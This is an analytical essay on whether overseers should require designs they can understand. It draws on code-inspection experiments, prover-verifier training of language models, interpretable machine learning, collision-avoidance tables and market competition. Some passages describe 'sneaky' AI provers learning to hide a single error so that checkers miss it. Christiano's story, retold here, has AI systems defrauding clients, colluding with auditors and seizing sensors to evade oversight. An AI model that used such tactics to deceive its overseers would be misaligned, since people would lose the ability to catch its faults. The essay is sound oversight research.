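| Group | Reading | Testing from the specification | Testing from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 29 students (1982) | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
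| 13 students (1983) | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

Reading was clearly the best method for the professionals, even though they had mostly used testing in their jobs and the code had no comments. They found about 3.3 faults an hour by reading and 1.8 by either kind of testing. A reader also knows where the fault is, while a tester who sees a wrong result still has to find its cause. In the first group of students, reading and testing from the specification did about equally well, and in the second group no method was reliably better than another.

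Earlier experiments had been less favourable to reading. Basili and Selby report that Hetzel found it inferior to testing around 1976, and that Myers found no difference in 1978. Both had used other ways of reading, so the advantage may depend on working out what the code does and writing it down. A NASA report, *A comparison of software verification techniques*, also found that reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost, but it probably describes the same professionals and so adds no independent support.

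These results concern methods of inspection. Comparing the programs is more useful for finding out whether simplicity helps. The next table does this for the professionals, with all three methods combined.

| Program | Lines | Faults present | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List handling | 147 | 7 | 5.2 | 75% |
| Text formatting | 169 | 9 | 4.2 | 47% |
| Bibliography database | 365 | 12 | 3.4 | 28% |

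People found the largest share of faults in the shortest program and the smallest share in the longest. This fits the case for legibility requirements, but three programs are too few to settle the matter, and some may have contained more obvious faults than others. Length is also a poor explanation for the gap between the two shorter programs, a list program and a formatter, which differ by only 22 lines. The list program has nine short routines that a reader can mostly check one at a time. For example, one routine is supposed to report whether a list is empty, but it wrongly reports that a list with one item is empty. The formatter has only three routines, and they share much of their data. If that is why people missed more faults in the formatter, an overseer who wants to catch faults should consider how a design divides into parts as well as how long it is.

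The experiment gives little support to people who prefer outcome tests. A test helps find a fault only if someone notices that the result is wrong, and the testers reported only about 70% of the faults visible in their own test results.

All of the faults were honest mistakes or imitations of them, but programmers have held contests to write short, tidy code that looks innocent and does something harmful. A typical trick uses an obscure rule of the programming language to make a line do something slightly different from what most readers would expect. The contests prove that a deliberate fault can fit into a program that any programmer can read. They don't show how often a careful inspector would miss one, because the public sees only the best entries.

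### Training an AI system to write for a weaker checker

Engineers can often simplify a program by hand. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train AI models to write solutions that people could check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school arithmetic problems, which are far easier than the mathematics AI systems have since tackled.

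The researchers first trained a model by rewarding it only for correct answers. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could reliably judge solutions by the original model. With the trained model's solutions they were slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most needed. The time limit may explain some of the decline, since longer solutions take longer to read.

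To restore legibility, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a small one, the *verifier*. Each round had two stages:

1. The researchers trained the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learned to give correct ones higher scores.
2. They told the prover at random to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that got high scores, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that did.

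They then added some of the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and started the next round with fresh copies of both models, so the new verifier trained on the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers.

The researchers want the game to produce a verifier that avoids an overseer's two errors, false refusals and false admissions. It should accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject wrong solutions from any sneaky prover of the same kind. They prove that an idealised version of the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold. Real models do not satisfy the proof's assumptions, and the researchers looked only for an approximation.

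In the main human experiment, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgments. Their accuracy and speed improved as the helpful prover went through more rounds of training. By the end, they could judge its solutions as well as those of the original model, although it now solved many more problems. This is striking because the researchers had trained the prover to satisfy a small verifier, not a person. But the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the share solved at 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model, so the legible model made twice as many mistakes.

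Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method exaggerated the loss of accuracy, because the prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They suggested training one model to find the answer and a second to explain it. Kim and Lee did this with smaller models. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of a set of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A model that Kim and Lee trained with roughly Kirchner and colleagues' method got 22.3%, though they admit that it may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

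The translator removes the loss of accuracy, but it isn't clear how much safety it adds. Kim and Lee observed that the solutions became shorter and better structured, but did not test whether people catch more errors in them. The translator preserves wrong answers as well as right ones, so about 43% of its solutions have a wrong answer that a checker must detect. The translation must reach the solver's answer but need not follow the solver's reasoning, so an overseer with an explanation duty might get a clear account of reasoning that played no part in the decision.

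### Feeling satisfied and being right

A legibility requirement works only if overseers notice when they don't understand. Basili and Selby asked the professionals what share of the faults they had found, and their average estimate was 75%, when the true figure was 50%. Afterward, they still preferred testing from the specification because they thought it was the most effective method, although they had found more faults by reading the code.

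Reading the code did give people a better sense of how well they were doing. For those who read it, the correlation between the share of faults they thought they had found and the share they had actually found was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.57 for those who tested from the code, and the researchers found no reliable relationship for those who tested from the specification. This favours inspection, but a high correlation does not rule out overconfidence, because the correlation would be perfect even if every reader overestimated their share by 25 percentage points.

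Confidence was also a poor guide in the apartment experiments. In the first experiment, people who saw a clear model that used two facts were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw a black-box model that used eight, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not follow the model's predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices.

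A persuasive proposer can exploit an inspector's overconfidence. Inspectors usually stop looking when they feel satisfied, and satisfying them may be easier than producing a sound design. The sneaky provers gradually got better at this. Their early solutions were full of obvious errors and irrelevant remarks, but their later ones were mostly sound, with the mistake confined to one place. In one example, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the rooms correctly, divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25, rounds up to four gallons, and charges each flatmate $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need only three gallons and owe $75 each. Every other step follows, and someone reading quickly may well check the method but not the division.

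Kirchner and colleagues also showed the sneaky solutions to human contractors, who detected a fairly high share of them, though the share fell from round to round. Only ten contractors took part, and they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so the researchers warn that practice or tiredness may have distorted the result. Tiredness could explain the decline, but practice can't, because it should have made the contractors better. This pilot is the only one of these experiments in which people inspected the work of a proposer that was trying to fool them. Because the contractors had only a minute for each solution, it is weak evidence about what professionals would catch if they had months to search a design for hidden harm.

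A proposer can cause the same problem without intending to deceive. In another version of the game, the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. After enough training, fewer than one in five of its answers were correct. An engineer whose firm rewards approved designs has a milder form of the same incentive.

### Warnings, procedures and machine checkers

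Some participants in the fourth apartment experiment saw a simple warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. They made better estimates than those who saw no warning, whether or not their model was clear, and the clear model's disadvantage nearly disappeared.

A checklist might work the same way, by directing inspectors' attention to things they tend to overlook. But the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the model when they wrote the warning. An overseer writing a checklist has to guess what will be wrong, and the list will cover the faults that earlier designs contained. A proposer who can find out what is on the list also learns where a deliberate fault would attract attention.

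Overseers don't need to know where a fault is to make inspectors commit to a judgment early. In the third apartment experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with clear models then corrected its mistake as well as anyone else. Basili and Selby's readers had to work out what the code did before they compared it with the specification. An overseer could similarly withhold the proposer's explanation until inspectors have written their own account of the design. Neither experiment tested this against a deliberate fault, but it would at least prevent the proposer from influencing how inspectors first interpret the design.

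The small verifier in OpenAI's game suggests that a machine could also help the human inspector examine a design, though its size matters. The researchers tried three ways of training new sneaky provers to fool verifiers of different sizes. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted all three from the second round on, for as long as the researchers kept up the attack. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three until the last of five rounds. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover produced nonsense.

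A verifier as large as the prover did badly too. It did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, although they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the result. If they are right, an overseer should be wary of having a copy of an AI system inspect that system's proposals.

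Training a verifier in this way also requires many problems with known answers, such as those in schoolbooks. An overseer considering a new kind of reactor, or a plan from a system more capable than any before it, has no such collection and would have to hope that a verifier trained on familiar problems could recognise faults in unfamiliar ones.

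## How much performance the rule gives up

An overseer who accepts only readable designs loses any extra performance that unreadable ones would offer, whether or not her inspectors catch any faults. For predictions from tables of data, that loss may often be close to zero. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be harder to understand. She finds that simple models often predict about as well as neural networks when the table's columns already mean something to people, such as a person's age or number of past arrests.

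Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules for the same task. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rules' false positive and false negative rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

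COMPAS is a weak test, though, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is a better one. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead, and it predicted as well as the black boxes. In earlier work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

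### Why a simple model can be nearly as good

Rudin's explanation starts from the limits of the data. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on things that no file records, such as a job offer or a quarrel. No model can predict these, so even the best one makes many mistakes, and quite different models can perform almost as well. Columns in the data also contain overlapping information. Older people, for example, have had more time to build up a record, so one model can rely on age where another relies on past offences. Researchers call the collection of nearly equally good models the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes a model that people can understand.

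The word "probably" is necessary because a large set could consist entirely of complicated models. Rudin presents the argument as a reason to expect good simple models, not as a proof that they exist. The argument also suggests where the rule would give up a lot of performance. In chess, the best move depends only on the position, so there is no noise to keep the best program from outperforming a simple one.

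Someone still has to find the simple model. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. λ is the accuracy the user will give up to have one fewer rule. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but theorems let CORELS skip most lists, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods which aim for very compact models take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The extra computing time is a minor drawback when a flawed model could send someone to prison.

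Rudin suggests a mandate that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. By design, the mandate gives up no accuracy. It also protects people less than a legibility requirement would, because it still allows a black box that predicts slightly better. That may be enough for an overseer worried about unfair bail decisions, but not for one worried about a rare disaster.

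The mandate is also hard to enforce, because a firm is unlikely to find an interpretable model if it doesn't look for one. Rudin would put the burden on the firm, and would treat selling a black box as a kind of false advertising if an equally accurate transparent model exists. Her weaker alternative is to make firms report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A firm could report a poor result after making little effort, although a rival or an academic could then embarrass it by getting a better one.

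### What recent comparisons found

Rudin was writing before the current generation of models for tables. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up a continuing comparison on 51 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053. They rank models by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means a model should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) published the full ranking of 99 entries at the end of October, in which their own model came eleventh.

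The best interpretable entry was the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It adds up separate contributions from each variable and from some pairs of variables, and a person can inspect each contribution as a graph. XGBoost is a widely used black box made of many decision trees. Kumo-Tabular, the leader, is a foundation model, which learns from many tables in advance and can then make predictions about a new one without retraining. The table's last column converts the ratings into expected wins.

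| Model | Type | Elo | Expected wins against tuned XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Black box | 1,957 | 97% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Black box | 1,336 | – |
| EBM, tuned | Interpretable | 1,220 | 34% |
| Linear model, tuned | Interpretable | 949 | 10% |

Against Kumo-Tabular, the EBM should win on only about one dataset in 70. This weakens the claim that interpretable models match the best black boxes, but Elo is based on wins and losses, regardless of their margin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an EBM and 0.8439 for CatBoost, a black box. This would count as a loss for the EBM under Elo, although patients would be unlikely to notice the difference. The EBM also scored the study's 88,413 test cases in a tenth of a second, while one foundation model took 19 minutes.

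Requiring a legible model sometimes lowers performance a lot. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, a simple model that people can read, scored 0.782 on one dataset, while XGBoost, which is harder to read, scored 0.815, where 1 is perfect. On another dataset, the scores were 0.476 and 0.942. Other readable models did better on the second dataset. A decision tree scored 0.844, and the researchers' own interpretable neural network scored 0.878. An overseer who tried only logistic regression would have estimated the performance loss at 0.466, but using the best interpretable model in the comparison reduced it to 0.064.

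The amount of accuracy lost therefore depends on what the overseer counts as legible. An EBM with 100 variables has at least 100 graphs, and people in the apartment experiments were already struggling with eight weights. In the lending study, most of the simple models' loss in accuracy came from cutting 518 variables to five. A looser standard loses less accuracy, but inspectors may be able to read the model without understanding it.

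TabArena may also overstate how much performance the rule gives up, because it tests models on fixed data. Erickson and colleagues point out that reworking the variables could improve results and change the ranking. Rudin's team found readable models most useful for that work.

### Why images and language are different

An "age" column means the same thing in every row, but the top left pixel of a photograph might be part of the sky in one picture and part of a bird in the next. A model has to combine thousands of pixels into edges, textures and shapes before it can recognise anything, and nobody has named most of the combinations it learns. Limiting the model to five pixels would be absurd. Language is similar, since a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

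Rudin describes a way to make part of such a model readable. Her colleagues trained networks to identify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of the training pictures. A network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. An inspector can see which parts a network matched, but a complicated network still determines what counts as a resemblance. If it matched two throats because of the lighting, the explanation would not show that.

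Accuracy figures can also overstate how well a black box will perform in use. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. The word reflected the equipment used rather than the condition of the patient's lungs, so a hospital with different machines might get much worse results. Some of the accuracy an overseer gives up by refusing such a model would have been lost in use anyway.

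No simple substitute for language models comes close to their performance. A person can't write down a few rules for translating a novel or answering questions about a contract, so refusing every model with unreadable workings means giving up these abilities altogether. Asking a language model to write out its reasoning in readable text is a much less demanding requirement, though it has its own drawbacks.

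### A marketing policy that fits in one sentence

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, asked how much profit a shop would lose if it had to be able to tell customers exactly how it chose who got a coupon. He required the whole policy, with no hidden weights, to fit in a single sentence made of conditions joined by "and", "or" or "either but not both". The sentence had to be short enough for a shop assistant to say in conversation.

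The data came from a retailer that sold mainly electronics. In 2003 it mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households. This randomization let Zhang estimate the profit from any rule for choosing recipients. He had about 150 facts about each customer's past purchases, and assumed a 45% profit margin and postage of 37 cents. He fitted the policies on 80% of the customers and tested them on the rest.

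Checking every three-condition sentence would have taken more than three weeks, so Zhang found the best single condition, kept it, added the best second condition, and so on. The resulting policy sends coupons to customers who bought a lot at Christmas but did not spend a lot in spring, and to customers who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

| Policy | Profit per customer |
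|---|---|
| Best black box (a neural network) | $3.03 |
| One sentence with three conditions | $2.80 |
| Causal forest (another black box) | $2.78 |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

Using the sentence instead of the network cost the retailer 23 cents per customer, or 7.5% of the profit. The network earned 61 cents more per customer than sending everyone a coupon, so using the sentence lost 38% of the gain from targeting. But Zhang chose the network because it did best among the black boxes he tested, so its measured lead is probably a little too large. When the sentence had more than three conditions, the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant.

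The two policies each sent coupons to about 18% of customers, but only about a third of the customers on the sentence's list were also on the network's. Rudin's argument gives reason to expect this, because models can perform almost equally well while treating individuals quite differently. If a customer asked why she got no coupon, the sentence would provide a true explanation, but she might have got one under another policy that was nearly as profitable.

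Zhang also tried training the network first and then looking for the sentence that best imitated it. That sentence earned only $2.59, because it also copied the network's mistakes. A firm that plans to use a readable policy should therefore design one from the start. The firm may still decide against it, because the loss for ten million customers is $2.3 million, while Zhang calculates that a $20 million fine with a 10% chance of enforcement would cost only $2 million on average.

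### Collision warnings from a table of numbers

Giving up performance does little harm if it means a coupon goes to the wrong household, but it could lead to deaths if the system is the onboard device that issues instructions to climb or descend when two airliners are on a collision course.

Engineers wrote the rules of the established system, TCAS II, by hand. The device divides the distance to the other aircraft by their closing speed. If the two are six nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, they have 30 seconds. When the time and the expected vertical gap both fall below set limits, the device works out whether climbing or descending would leave more room and tells the pilot which to do. Nancy Leveson, who reviewed Darlington's code for Ontario Hydro, later led a group that wrote out the requirements for TCAS II in tables that aviation experts could check.

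Each rule is readable, but engineers found the whole system hard to improve because the rules affect one another. Raising a limit to give pilots more warning also gives them more alerts about aircraft that would have passed safely. Pilots who get many nuisance alerts may start to ignore them.

Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed the replacement, ACAS X, for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They modeled how aircraft and pilots are likely to move, and assigned a penalty to each bad result, such as a high one for a collision and a low one for an alert. A computer then worked backwards from the moment the aircraft would meet, and calculated the expected penalty for every possible instruction in every situation. The device in the cockpit looks up its situation in the resulting table and gives the instruction with the lowest expected penalty. In a simplified version where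 the penalty for a collision is 10,000 times the penalty for an alert, the device would warn the pilot as soon as a warning reduced the chance of collision by more than 1 in 10,000.

The table holds millions of numbers, and nobody can read it as a set of reasons. In simulations, Mykel Kochenderfer and his colleagues at the laboratory found that the optimised tables lowered the risk of collision and produced fewer alerts than TCAS II. The size of the gain depends on which encounters the researchers simulate, and real collisions are too rare to confirm it directly.

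Several things made the less readable design acceptable to regulators. The FAA expected changes in air traffic to bring aircraft closer together, which would have made the old rules produce many more nuisance alerts. Experts could not read the table, but they could read and dispute the model and the costs. The developers tested the system on huge numbers of simulated encounters, on recorded radar data and in flight. Pilots would still hear the same kinds of short instruction. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and his colleagues proved, under stated assumptions, when such instructions are safe. They also found cases where the version of the system at that time gave advice that conflicted with their theorem. The standards body RTCA published requirements for the airliner version in 2018, after about a decade of work.

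A strict legibility requirement would have kept the older rules in use, with more risk and more nuisance alerts. But the case for an exception was unusually good. Engineers understand how aircraft move, they could simulate the dangerous situations, and nothing would make the table behave differently during a test. Air traffic controllers also already keep aircraft apart, so the device is only a last resort. ACAS X is therefore weak support for accepting an unreadable design that lacks these advantages.

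### When there is more to read

Reading a design takes time, even when it is simple enough to understand. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

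The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to review. The typical request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
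| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. A reviewer who doesn't comment may still have understood the change, so comments are only a rough sign of care.

These figures give an idea of how much output a stricter rule would have given up. The share of requests that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but volume grew 3.1 times, so people commented on about 1.7 times as many requests as before. If the company had insisted on keeping the share at 39%, and its reviewers could have done no more than they did, it could have handled only 1.7 times its earlier volume, giving up nearly half its output. The rule thus gives up more performance as proposers become more productive,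 even if none of their designs becomes harder to read.

The company did not obviously suffer from reading less. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. An overseer worried about a rare, hidden fault would learn little from these measures.

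### The forest that was easy to count

The losses described so far can be measured within a few months or years. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes one that took most of a century to appear. In the late 18th century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber their forests held and how much they could cut each year. This was hard to work out in a natural forest, where trees of many species and ages grow among shrubs and dead wood. Foresters therefore cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of one species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows at the same time. An official could then estimate the timber from a table, and unskilled workers could follow simple instructions for cutting it.

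The first planting did very well, and foresters in other countries copied the method. Problems appeared with the second planting, around 80 years later, once the first trees had matured. Scott explains that the first crop had grown on rich soil left by the old forest, and that the new forest did not replenish this soil. Rows of identical trees were also more vulnerable to storms and to pests that specialised in one species. He cites a German forester's estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30%. Villagers lost out much sooner, because they had used the old forest for grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the officials' accounts.

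The example shows that measuring the performance lost to legibility too early can mislead. A review after 50 years would have found the tidy forest easier to manage and more productive. Someone who compares a readable design with an obscure one on a few standard measures could underestimate the loss in the same way, if the obscure design does useful things that nobody measured.

The comparison has limits, though. The foresters were also trying to grow as much valuable timber as possible, so that goal deserves some of the blame that Scott gives to legibility. Scott also uses "legible" to mean easy for a distant official to count and control, which is different from being understood. The foresters could count every tree without knowing how the soil stayed fertile. An overseer might have saved the old forest by refusing to let them replant until they could explain why the new one would keep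 growing.

That overseer would have refused a change to something that already worked. A legibility requirement best prevents this kind of loss when she applies it to new proposals. If she also applies it to existing systems and orders people to replace whatever they cannot explain, she risks repeating the foresters' mistake.

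## Why competition presses organisations to relax the rule

How much a firm loses by requiring legibility depends partly on what its rivals do. An electronics retailer that replaced its neural network with Zhang's one-sentence coupon policy would lose 7.5% of the profit from its mailing. A retailer with no close rival could absorb the loss. But if a competing chain kept its network, it could spend the extra profit on lower prices, and some of the retailer's customers would leave.

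Critics of legibility requirements conclude that the rule cannot last, even if every manager in an industry sincerely wants to understand what their firm deploys. They argue that if one firm drops the rule and offers something cheaper or better, customers will move to it without knowing or caring why, and investors will follow. Managers who keep the rule then lose business until they give in or the owners replace them. Even if none give in, the firms that keep the rule shrink and the others grow, so the rule governs less and less of what people buy.

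### A game with two firms

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two firms sell similar products. Each can stay legible, using only designs its overseers understand, or go opaque, using whichever designs perform best.

| | B stays legible | B goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays legible** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A goes opaque** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

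Firms A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Going opaque raises A's profit from 3 to 4 if B is legible, and from 1 to 2 if B is opaque. The same is true for B, so both firms drop the rule and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each by keeping it.

A regulator can change the outcome by fining opaque firms. Once the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) exceeds 1, each firm does better by staying legible whatever the other does. A fine of 10 is enough only if the regulator catches more than one offender in ten. The fine that Zhang considered for a large retailer was too small by this standard.

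Firms in this position should welcome the fine, since it raises their profits from 2 to 3. Firms that lobby against such rules may face different payoffs. Suppose that both firms earn 3.5 when both are opaque, because opaque designs save money and the accidents mostly hurt other people. With an expected penalty of 1.5, two legible firms will both keep the rule, since a firm that went opaque alone would earn only 2.5. But two opaque firms will both stay opaque, since each earns 2 and would earn 1 if it alone became legible again. The penalty is therefore enough to preserve the rule, but restoring it would take an expected penalty above 2.5. An overseer who expects to want the rule later has a reason to impose it before firms abandon legible designs.

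Firms that compete year after year can sometimes enforce the rule themselves. In the original game, suppose each firm stays legible until it catches the other cheating, then goes opaque for good. If cheating is noticed within a year, the cheating firm gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so cheating is worthwhile only if the firm values next year's profit at less than half of this year's. Few firms are that impatient. But a competitor looking at a finished product often can't tell whether its maker understands it. If cheating stays hidden for five years, it is worthwhile for any firm that values next year's profit at less than 87% of this year's, which would include many firms that are short of money.

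### Small advantages that grow

The game gives each firm a fixed profit, but firms that reinvest their profits can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two firms start with equal shares of a market, and the opaque one gains 5% on the other every year. After ten years it is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times as large as the other and has about 62% of the market.

This calculation applies only if the advantage recurs. A one-time 5% improvement in a design leaves its owner 5% ahead. The lead compounds when each opaque design helps the firm produce the next one sooner, or when profits pay for expansion. It shrinks if the legible firm can copy the useful parts of its rival's products in a form that people can read.

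Accidents may not correct the imbalance, even though opaque firms should have more of them. Suppose ten opaque firms each have a 5% chance per year of a failure that destroys them. After ten years about six remain, each 63% larger than a legible firm that started at the same size. Together, the six are slightly smaller than ten such legible firms (6 × 1.63 ≈ 9.8), so the opaque firms have gained nothing as a group. But the managers of legible firms will compare themselves with the six survivors, and the rule will look unnecessary.

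Legible systems can be competitive. Necula and Lee's packet filters came with proofs and still ran faster than the alternatives, and Rudin's team improved its models by reading them. A firm usually wants to understand its own product well enough to repair it. The argument that the rule can't last is therefore strongest where the best design far outperforms the best readable one and is reliable enough that its owner seldom has to inspect its workings.

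### A world that people judge by results

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined where this pressure could lead in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). (Outer alignment means giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want.) In the story, AI systems design factories, robots, investments and weapons. People understand the designs at first. As the work speeds up, they can no longer say why one robot is better than another, and eventually "humans just evaluate these things by results". They check that investors get their money, customers like the products, and American cities survive the war games.

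People in the story lose the ability to apply a legibility requirement, though nobody repeals one, and competition keeps them from stopping until they recover it. For some time they could still close the new factories while experts worked out what was happening inside. But a country that did this alone would be resigning itself to "military irrelevance", and AI systems produce convincing forecasts of what would follow if the United States stopped and China did not. Governments keep making regulations, some of which work well, but they can tell which proposals would make the country less competitive. They strongly prefer those that would not, so a legibility requirement would be hard to adopt.

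The story then follows the outcome tests that replaced the rule. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the investment looks profitable until the client tries to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the communications so that all seems well. People fix each problem by penalising frauds discovered later and by adding cameras, satellites and auditors of the auditors. These measures work until AI systems are building the sensors too. People can then no longer tell a real warning from a false one, and the systems eventually seize the sensors and leave no trace in any report.

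Christiano's story shows that the steps can fit together but not how likely they are, and he does not present it as a forecast. He writes that alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expects, perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years. He thinks a much slower change would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

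The story does identify a pressure that the two-firm game leaves out. Each firm in the game could still choose the legible design, but in the story that option gradually disappears because nobody maintains the expertise to produce or judge one. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that they are likely to automate this work too. A firm's practical need to understand its own tools would then no longer slow it down.

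### When explanations cost nothing

Competition can make a duty to explain backfire even if complying costs firms nothing. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models a market in which two firms offer products that depend on AI, such as loans. It assumes that explanations cost the firms nothing, do not make the AI less accurate, and do not help anyone steal or attack it.

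Customers in the model differ in two ways. Some care more than others about quality, and different customers find different explanations useful. A rejected borrower might learn a lot from one lender's account of how it weighs income, and little from another's account of how it weighs past debts. A customer's satisfaction with a firm is

θ*q* − *p* − *t*(1 − ξ)*d*,

where *q* is the product's quality, *p* is its price, and θ is how much the customer cares about quality. The last term is the annoyance of a poor explanation. It depends on the distance *d* between the explanation the customer wants and the kind the firm gives, on how much such a mismatch matters (*t*), and on how much the firm explains (ξ, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything). Each firm decides whether to offer explanations, then sets its quality, then its price. Higher quality costs more, at a rate β. A policymaker who wants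 the largest total of profits and customer satisfaction sets ξ, and either forces both firms to explain that much or lets each choose between that level and no explanation.

When everything is explained, the last term is zero for every customer, so nobody has a reason to stay with the firm whose explanations suit them. In a simplified case where two firms of equal, fixed quality explain different things, and serving a customer costs them nothing, each charges *t*(1 − ξ). If *t* is 10, the price is 10 with no explanation, 5 with half, and zero with everything explained.

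A price war benefits customers while it lasts, but firms will look for another way to stand apart. In Mohammadi and colleagues' model of a market where customers are divided over quality, one firm offers the lowest possible quality and the other charges twice as much. Letting firms differ in how much they explain can prevent ruinous price competition and give customers more variety. The researchers therefore find that requiring full explanations can leave both firms and consumers worse off than a lower requirement would.

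They also find that mandatory explanation often makes society better off, though a voluntary standard or an unregulated market sometimes does as well. When quality divides customers, both firms are willing to explain voluntarily. When tastes in explanation divide them and the two firms explain different things, only the higher-quality firm explains voluntarily, and only if ξ is above 1 − 1/(36β*t*). If β*t* is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.72. A regulator who relies on volunteers may therefore have to set a higher standard.

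The model provides only a limited argument against a legibility requirement. Its explanations go to customers, who value them for their own sake, and no overseer uses them to block dangerous designs. Nothing in the model can injure or defraud anyone, so a fault that an explanation might have revealed does no harm. The model also treats explanations as free, which removes the disadvantage that leads firms to drop the rule in the two-firm game. Still, it gives a good reason not to assume that more explanation is always better for the people who receive it.

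### A secure computer that few people would buy

Digital Equipment, one of the largest American computer makers of the 1980s, tried to sell legibility. In 1983 the US Department of Defense had published criteria, known as the Orange Book, that sorted computer systems into security classes from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. For A1, developers had to specify the design formally, prove that the specification was consistent with the security policy, and show how the code corresponded to the specification.

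Digital aimed for A1 with a small kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel divided one machine into several virtual machines and kept them apart, so that secret and unclassified work could share the hardware. Each virtual machine ran one of Digital's ordinary operating systems, VMS or Ultrix, so customers could keep their existing programs. Inspectors needed to understand only the kernel, as Anderson had recommended.

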